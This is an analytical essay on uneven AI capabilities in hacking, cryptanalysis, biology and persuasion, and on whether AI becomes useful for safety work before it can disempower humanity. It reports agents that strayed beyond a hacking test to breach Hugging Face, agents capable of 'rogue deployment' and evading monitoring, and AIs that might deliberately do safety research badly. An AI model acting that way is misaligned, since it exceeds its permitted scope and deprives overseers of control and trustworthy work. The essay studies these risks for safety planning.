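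Seven months ahead means that the model scored in April what the trend predicted for November. This compares its hacking with that of earlier models, so some of the lead could reflect a better model overall. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes a dispute on this point. Ramez Naam found that Mythos Preview was well above the general trend of Anthropic's own models but not above the trend across all companies, because Claude models had been substantially behind OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether that analysis was meaningful. If Naam is right, hacking is ahead of general ability by most of the seven months. Mowshowitz concluded that hacking had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary", and that other abilities probably had not.

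The essay *How good is Mythos?* argued that there had been no leap even in hacking. It considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tied on all the evaluations, and it placed Mythos Preview almost exactly on the trend for a Microsoft benchmark. Much of this disagreement arises because testers used two versions of the model. Epoch AI explains that the early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one that Glasswing members received was much stronger. The Microsoft score came from the early version, on a test of defence in which the model writes rules for detecting attacks. The essay also relied on CyberGym, a test on which the best models already scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests show a wide gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

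The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and companies that suddenly search far more will find more flaws with almost any capable model.

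The software library curl allows a fairer comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find.

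Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview was better mainly at sorting the results. A model that can write exploits can use them to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people a great deal of time.

### From test networks to real targets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out whole attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, in which an agent must find its own way through a network of several computers. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

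Nobody was watching these networks for intruders or responding to them, and the agent lost no marks for setting off alarms, according to AISI caveats that a reader quotes in an online discussion dgavey opened with *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A real attacker who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes. AISI therefore could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported on the news site Digit. On another test of complete attacks, from the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time and its June successor, Mythos 5, succeeded 36.7% of the time.

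The question about stronger targets was partly answered in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, which ranks dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

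Memorisation may have inflated one of the scores that OpenAI gives as evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one that it remembered.

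OpenAI responded by building a version with 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a single web file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Astra could not have memorized attacks that rely on unknown flaws. The tests used real, current software, though again no security team was trying to stop the model.

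By then, OpenAI's models had already inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agents were taking a hacking test and went outside their task. Astra was not involved. When OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The incident shows that current models can breach a working company's systems, but not how they would fare against a defender who expects them.

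AI hacking is now limited largely by the safeguards people have put in place. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can also repair flaws before attackers get hold of similar models. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

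### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Most hacking takes advantage of mistakes in how people wrote or set up their software. But a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, can make a system vulnerable even when its software has no mistakes. AI began to find weaknesses in that mathematics in the second half of 2026.

In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers discovered with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES normally scrambles data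 in at least ten rounds, but researchers often study versions with fewer. The new attack works on a seven-round version and is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human research had achieved, according to an article reposted by Human Progress. Neither discovery affects a system in use.

More serious findings followed. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should resist quantum computers. The notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic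 curves, two families of methods that protect much of the internet's traffic.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, though researchers expected the attacks to improve. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can, so a method that works only years from now could still expose messages sent today.

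On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret and have brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

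Accounts differ on whether all the companies paused the research. VandeHei writes that the government asked them to and that it is unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters report, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company could hold that view and still have agreed to the NSA's request. Reuters's sources also say the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to require that the agency see any significant finding first.

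Code-breaking is largely mathematics, one of AI's greatest strengths, so these discoveries may not come from a separate talent for hacking. Exploit development relies on coding, and an agent finds out at once whether an attack has worked. Better mathematics and coding would probably improve hacking even if no developer trained a model for it. Hacking is therefore ahead of AI's general level for much the same reasons that mathematics and coding are. A developer would have trouble holding it back without also holding back some of the abilities customers pay for.

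### Biology on paper and at the bench

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in hacking but missed all four provisional thresholds that OpenAI uses to look for that level in biology. In the biology tests, the model works on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and predicts the results of mostly unpublished experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional mark for Critical |
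|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On three of the four, OpenAI also reported results for a version of Astra that does not refuse dangerous requests. That version did slightly better on two and worse on the third, so refusals do not explain the low scores.

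OpenAI set its hacking and biology thresholds separately, and the biology ones may be stricter, so passing in hacking and missing in biology does not by itself show a spike. The biology thresholds come from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI expects to change them. Progress since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is better evidence. Astra did far better than Sol on recent browser flaws, but about the same on the virus shells (0.528 against Sol's 0.529) and the coronaviruses (0.45 against 0.43). Its predictions about the human protein improved more, from 0.30 to 0.40.

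Models do much better at written questions about laboratory work. In one of OpenAI's tests, they must explain why an experiment went wrong. Scientists wrote the 156 questions around procedures they had used themselves, including details that are not available online. Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra. Its score of 57.8% on a virology exam was the highest SecureBio had recorded, but its 65.9% on a test about human pathogens was little different from Sol's 66.5%.

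*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners carry out laboratory work, which is different from explaining a failed experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners in a real laboratory attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

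AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group completed them, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

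This null result is weak evidence about late 2026, partly because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The beginners also got their advice from mid-2025 models. Later models are more accurate and better at following a long piece of work, and people are more used to working with them. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who can already do the bench work and might gain more from help with design.

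The trial still gives a good reason for caution about written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., April 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on an exam where expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. Models were therefore already well ahead of experts on this exam when the trial began, yet the beginners got little help from them. Astra's 57.8% is on the same exam, though SecureBio left refused questions out of its calculation. A further gain of that size does not show that a beginner would now succeed in the lab, which only another trial with current models could show.

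Anthropic's decisions reflect the same uncertainty. The company has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's caution about Opus 5.5 is compatible with the null result of the trial, because a developer that cannot rule out a danger can still treat the model as dangerous.

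Someone who wants to misuse biology still needs materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory skill, none of which a chatbot provides. Hacking has no comparable obstacle, because an AI agent can do nearly all of the work on a computer.

### What persuasion experiments measure

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Whether he was right depends on which people the AI is compared with.

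AI has beaten paid amateurs at persuasion. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports on an online quiz with 1,242 Americans. Some took the quiz while chatting with a persuader who pushed them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

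| | Followed the AI persuader | Followed the human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| When it pushed the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When it pushed a wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

The AI's advantage over human persuaders was largest when it was misleading people, lowering their quiz scores by about 15 percentage points compared with people who had no persuader. The advantage shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people got used to the AI's style. The human persuaders were members of the public who were offered a modest bonus, not professional negotiators, campaigners or fraudsters.

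*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is the largest study of changes in political opinion. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, typically for about nine minutes. In the most persuasive set-up, AI moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These are large effects for a short conversation. Among participants contacted again a month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. If the 15.9-point effect faded at the same rate, about six points would be left.

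The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but this also made the AI less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

The study also suggests that persuasion is only loosely tied to general ability. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, whereas extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. With such training, a small, freely available model could match a version of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Persuasion could therefore jump ahead of general ability if someone trained a model specifically for it, even without access to a leading model. Steady progress in general ability would not produce such a jump quickly.

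AI can persuade people of false things too. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was about as good at strengthening belief in the theory as at weakening it, and the standard version had similar effects. A later conversation correcting the false claims undid the change, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theory. Since the participants started out undecided, the experiment does not show that AI could win over someone firmly opposed.

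An average effect is also a poor guide to whether an AI could convince a particular person. Suppose an AI needs five officials to believe the same falsehood, and each is as easy to mislead as a quiz taker. If their decisions are independent, the AI's chance of convincing all five is 0.457 to the fifth power, or about 2%, compared with about 0.6% for the human persuaders. The AI is more than three times as likely to succeed but would still almost always fail, and real officials would have more at stake and colleagues to consult. An advantage of this size matters much more when an AI can talk to millions of people and needs to persuade only some of them, as in a close election.

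Even there, the experiments probably overstate the effect, because participants were paid to stay in the conversation and usually heard only one side. A political campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents can use AI as well. On the other hand, the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and none measured the effect of talking to the same trusted AI every day for a year. Altman's prediction holds if "superhuman" means better than a typical person in a short text chat, but the experiments don't support it if the word means better than the most persuasive people.

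| | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead is it? | Seven months ahead of its own trend in April 2026; at OpenAI's Critical level by September | Ahead of experts on some written tests, but below OpenAI's Critical marks for predicting experiments | Ahead of paid amateurs; improves slowly with general ability but quickly with special training |
| Do the tests reflect real harm? | Largely: they include unknown flaws in real software, and agents breached a real company, but most tests lack active defenders | Weakly: most are written questions or harmless stand-ins, and the laboratory trial used models from 2025 | Partly: real changes of opinion, but in short, paid conversations |
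| What still limits it? | Security teams, faster repairs, restricted access and the models' refusals | Bench skills, materials, weak prediction and the models' refusals | Getting people's attention, effects that fade, and opponents who answer back |

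## Could AI become dangerous before it is useful enough for safety work?

AI could become dangerous first, because danger and usefulness depend on different abilities, which may develop in either order. An AI might become able to overpower people through hacking while it was still a poor safety researcher. But if overpowering people also takes years of planning against opponents, AI could do more than a year of useful safety work before it became able to do that.

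### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The idea of a safe-use window comes from a 2025 essay by Carlsmith, who calls it the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". It has two conditions. First, leading AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the risks of AI, if people can get them to do the work. Second, no attempt by those systems to disempower humanity can have more than a trivial chance of success against the countermeasures in place. Even a hostile AI could meet this second condition, because it concerns the systems' capabilities rather than their motives.

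The safety work Carlsmith thinks AI could do includes alignment research, repairing insecure software, watching for AI agents running without permission, speeding up vaccines against engineered diseases, forecasting the dangers of the next model, and helping rivals negotiate an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. These jobs need different abilities, so each may have its own window. For instance, AI might be able to help with negotiations before it can do alignment research.

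People propose slowing AI progress during the window when systems can give powerful help with safety research but cannot yet take over, because extra time is most useful then. Suppose governments and companies could pause progress for one year in total. If they paused during the window, they would get a year of that help. If they paused too early, people would have to do the research largely by themselves, and if they paused too late, they would be working with systems able to overpower them.

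Carlsmith does not find this decisive, because restraint may not be in fixed supply. An early slowdown could give governments practice and leave them with inspection systems that make a later one easier. A plan to move fast and slow down only at the last moment also raises doubts about whether anyone will slow down. And the window is riskier than the time before it, since countermeasures may be all that stops the systems from taking over, and companies could use the same systems to speed up AI development.

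AI companies have planned around such a window too. OpenAI's 2023 goal of building a "roughly human-level" alignment researcher depended on one. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, describes a middle period called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". In this period, AI is starting to be able to replace people in any remote job but is not dramatically superhuman in most fields, and people can still loosely follow how it succeeds. Bowman warns that the period may end abruptly if AI-assisted research begins to speed itself up. He also acknowledges that his scheme assumes risk and capability rise together in a fairly predictable way. Uneven abilities undermine that assumption, because a system can be unremarkable in most fields and still pose the risks he expects from a much more capable one.

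Carlsmith is unsure that people will benefit from a sweet spot. It might pass too quickly to matter, or it might be hard to tell whether a particular system is in it. People might also fail to get useful work out of the systems, either because nobody can judge whether the research is good or because power-seeking AIs deliberately do safety research badly while doing other work well. Or there may be no sweet spot, because AI becomes useful and dangerous at the same level of ability. Carlsmith draws the two levels as equal in a diagram of this last possibility, but adds in a footnote that AI might become dangerous first.

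### Two dates instead of one line

Carlsmith's diagrams treat capability as a single line. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that this is obviously an oversimplification, but a reasonable one in a toy model as long as people remember that it is a toy. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. Wentworth was more troubled by whose capability the line represents, because developers have different systems and safeguards, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

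Both problems become easier to handle if two dates replace the line. Let U be the month in which AI becomes useful enough for safety work, and D the month in which some AI becomes dangerous enough to disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. Then:

length of the window = D − U

If D comes before U, the window closes before it opens.

Suppose first that AI ability can be measured on one scale, that AI becomes useful for safety work at 60 and dangerous at 80, and that it improves by 2 points a month. The window in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous lasts (80 − 60) / 2 = 10 months. If AI starts at 32, it becomes useful in month 14 and dangerous in month 24.

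Now suppose research skill still matures in month 14, but danger depends on a separate skill, such as hacking, that matures in month 8. If that skill is enough by itself, AI is dangerous for six months before it is much help with safety work. If a takeover also needs long-horizon planning, and planning matures only in month 30, safety researchers have 16 months of useful AI help before AI becomes dangerous.

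| What danger depends on | Useful (U) | Dangerous (D) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same scale as usefulness | Month 14 | Month 24 | 10 months |
| One skill that matures in month 8 | Month 14 | Month 8 | None |
| That skill and planning, which matures in month 30 | Month 14 | Month 30 | 16 months |

An AI can carry out a plan once every ability the plan requires is good enough, and D is the month when the first such plan becomes possible.

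The 16-month window depends on the assumption that safety research does not need the same long-horizon planning. If an AI has to run long research projects by itself, it won't be useful for safety work until month 30 either, and the window disappears. But human researchers can do the planning by choosing the questions and dividing the work into shorter tasks, as people at OpenAI were still doing for its research "intern" in September 2026. A delay in AI's ability to plan therefore lengthens the window mainly if people are willing to keep directing the research.

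Whether a slowdown lengthens the window depends on when it begins. In the one-scale case, a year-long halt that begins in month 10 delays both dates by a year, so the window still lasts 10 months. A halt of the same length that begins in month 18 delays only the danger date, so the window grows to 22 months. To time a halt well, people would need to know both dates. If the forecast of each date could be wrong by six months in either direction, a window forecast to last 10 months could last up to 22, or AI could become dangerous as much as two months before it is useful enough for safety work.

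### When AI research skill comes first

One of Carlsmith's practical worries, which he calls "uneven capability arrival", is that the abilities needed to automate AI development may arrive well before those needed for safety work. AI would then speed up progress towards danger while people were still doing most of the safety research.

In the one-scale case, suppose AI starts to double the pace of progress in month 14. The remaining 20 points then take five months instead of ten, so AI becomes dangerous in month 19. If good safety research also needs a kind of judgment that AI lacks until month 18, the window for that research lasts only one month, and there is no window at all if AI lacks that judgment until month 20.

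AI is probably already speeding up AI development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by perhaps ten times to produce this effect, because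 experiments also need computing power and easy discoveries run out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. The figures also describe tasks with clear answers. Safety research includes many of these, but it also has to determine whether a model behaves well because of its aims or because it expects a test, and no automatic check can grade that answer.

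The acceleration was hard to see from outside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. That reading no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included. A company could therefore enter or leave the window before anyone outside could notice.

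### When one strong ability closes the window

A single mature ability could cut short the time for using AI in safety work only if it is enough to disempower humanity, defences lag behind it, and some person or AI can use it.

An AI that can cause terrible harm may still be unable to disempower humanity. An attack that cut off a country's electricity for a month could kill many people and still leave its government in charge. To disempower humanity by hacking alone, an AI would have to keep control while people disconnected machines, restored backups and hunted for the intruder. That gets easier as people put computers in charge of more factories, weapons and vehicles, so an AI that cannot do it today could become able to without getting any better at hacking.

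The danger depends partly on defences, because defenders can often use the same ability as attackers. Suppose a developer gives a new hacking model to the makers of important software four months before attackers have anything like it. If repairs take three months, the flaws will be fixed before attackers can use them, but if repairs take ten, the software will be exposed for six months. Carlsmith points out that AI could in principle transform security by proving mathematically that large amounts of code are safe. But companies would still have to install the repaired code, and updating old systems in hospitals or power stations may take much longer than the analysis. The delay could be worse in biology, since vaccines need trials and factories.

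Someone, either a person or the AI itself, also has to be able to use the ability. A person needs access to the model and a way around its refusals. An AI acting alone has to form plans, stick to them and evade monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Starting one falls far short of overpowering anyone, and METR found the same agents weak at stealth and strategy. But the finding means that nobody can assume AIs won't try to use a dangerous ability.

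On Carlsmith's definition, the window closes as soon as an AI has the option to take over, whether or not it wants power. He calls the next stage the "spicy zone", in which people rely on AIs choosing not to take over. Safety work can continue in this stage, but only if people have already made enough progress on the AIs' motives.

Many dangerous abilities will meet only some of these requirements, so they may force companies to restrict a model without closing the window. Hacking fits this description so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited access to models because of it, but nobody has shown that hacking of this kind would be enough to disempower humanity. Companies also set some warning levels deliberately low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of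 catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Restrictions can still shorten the window for some people. If safety researchers at universities get a model four months after the company's own staff, the 16-month window in the earlier case lasts only 12 months for them. A model that refuses to discuss attacks may also refuse to help test a defence. But restrictions can also delay the danger date by keeping a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. Whether the restrictions help overall depends on who gets an exemption.

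### Clever enough to help, too weak to rebel

Some sceptics think no AI will be both clever enough to solve alignment and too weak to rebel. They argue that to solve alignment on humans' behalf, an AI would have to outdo the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer. Many fast copies of such a system might already be able to take over.

The sceptics also think the AI would probably understand its own position well enough to notice if its aims differed from its developers'. Instructions constantly conflict, and an AI that asked a person about every trade-off would get nothing done, so a useful AI must be good at reconciling competing aims. It would be especially likely to notice a difference after the equivalent of years spent studying what drives AI systems. Even if a suitable level of ability exists, the sceptics expect companies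 to go straight past it in pursuit of better models.

Defenders of the plan reply that people could get useful work out of an AI they distrust by limiting its access, checking its output and using other systems to monitor it, so the plan does not depend on the AI being ignorant of its own aims. Handing over all safety research would require an AI that people trust, since a system with that much responsibility could seize control if it aimed to. Supervised help requires much less trust. The supervised AI would not have to solve the whole problem, only help make the next system trustworthy enough for a handover. That next system would need to be just good enough to take on the research, not vastly superhuman.

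Uneven abilities weaken the sceptics' argument, because an AI could be an excellent mathematician and programmer but poor at deceiving people or planning against them. They also make it harder to get the system defenders hope for, one that is only just good enough, because its other skills may be far beyond people's by the time its weakest research skill is adequate. Some defenders think no essential skill will lag that far behind, at least if developers work on it. AI's taste and judgment have improved slowly compared with its mathematics, which is a reason to doubt this, although people could supply some of the judgment.

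The sceptics also object that partial help may not add up to a solution. Alignment could be a problem where every piece of work brings a solution closer, or it could have a hard part that no amount of work will solve without a breakthrough. Even if AI could do most of the work, the rest might take people too long. Suppose the whole problem would take people ten years, and AI could do 80% of the work almost instantly. People would still need two years for the rest, which is longer than either window in the table. If AI could do 90%, they would need one year, which fits into the 16-month window but not the 10-month one.

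Partial help from AI could also go into work other than alignment. If AI spent the early part of the window repairing software or improving the monitoring of other AIs, that would delay the point at which AI becomes dangerous and leave more time for the harder work of alignment. Such work is also easier to check than a theory of an AI's goals, so an untrustworthy AI would find it harder to do the work badly without anyone noticing.

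### Can developers shape an AI's abilities?

Developers might be able to preserve a period when AI is useful for safety work but not yet dangerous by holding back dangerous abilities while useful ones improve. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it planned to publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

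Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous Kimi model and a rival DeepSeek model.

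| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only 9.5 of the 57.2 points the model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. The two models came out a few months apart, so if the skill had risen steadily between them, the loss would equal a delay of a few weeks. The true effect could be larger, because a test on which a model already scores 90% leaves little room to show how much stronger it is.

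The small effect fits the view that hacking skill comes largely from coding skill, because Kimi K3.1 Pro remained very good at coding (65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5). Biology may be easier to separate from coding, since a model can learn to program without reading about viruses, but Moonshot's experiment did not test that.

In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless. According to the scores in the table, the removal helped, since it left Kimi K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's freely downloadable model instead of above it. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model therefore gained little from the new one. But the protection is fragile, because Moonshot published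 the weights in early November, and anyone with enough computing power can now train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot took out.

Developers could also try to make AI useful sooner by training it specifically for safety research. Making AI useful a month earlier lengthens the window for safety work by as much as making it dangerous a month later. It also requires less cooperation, because one company can build an AI that is good at safety research, while delaying danger requires restraint from every company near the frontier. However, the skills that make an AI good at safety research, such as designing experiments and finding faults in a model, also make it better at building more powerful AI. Unless the company limits what the system works on, AI could become dangerous sooner too.

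## What can safety rules use in place of a human-level line?

A safety rule needs a trigger, which is a measured value at which somebody must act. "Human level" makes a poor trigger because AI reaches it at different times in different abilities. The main substitutes are to set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, to limit one general measure, or to track an AI's weakest and strongest abilities together. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why people would want a substitute.

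### The AGI clause

When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would cover only technology that came before AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board's reading of a vague term could therefore end Microsoft's access to technology it had paid billions of dollars to help develop.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

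In April 2026 they revised the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The payments therefore didn't depend on whether Greg Brockman was right when he said in September that the AGI era had begun. A fixed date works for sharing revenue, but a safety rule has to depend on what the AI can do.

### A threshold for each dangerous ability

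The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks. These frameworks mostly rely on dangerous capability thresholds. The developer starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and identifies which AI ability would make it much more likely. It then states in advance what level of that ability would require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such weapons.

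The most direct test is a trial like the one with laboratory beginners, in which participants attempt a harmless version of an attack's main steps. If 5% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the model has quadrupled the success rate. Someone still has to decide whether 20% is enough to cross the threshold, because the frameworks mostly describe thresholds in words, not numbers. Such trials are also slow, so developers rely heavily on written questions and stand-in tasks.

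OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

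| Company and version | Abilities with thresholds | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, AI research, manipulation, reasoning that could undermine human control | Added, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No threshold |

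Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, in 2023. The company now handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on use in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. It reserves thresholds for risks that are measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to reverse, and gradual damage to public debate does not fit those conditions well. Five months after this change, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's choice is easier to defend when models become more persuasive through ordinary progress than when they do so through special training, which can make a single model much more persuasive.

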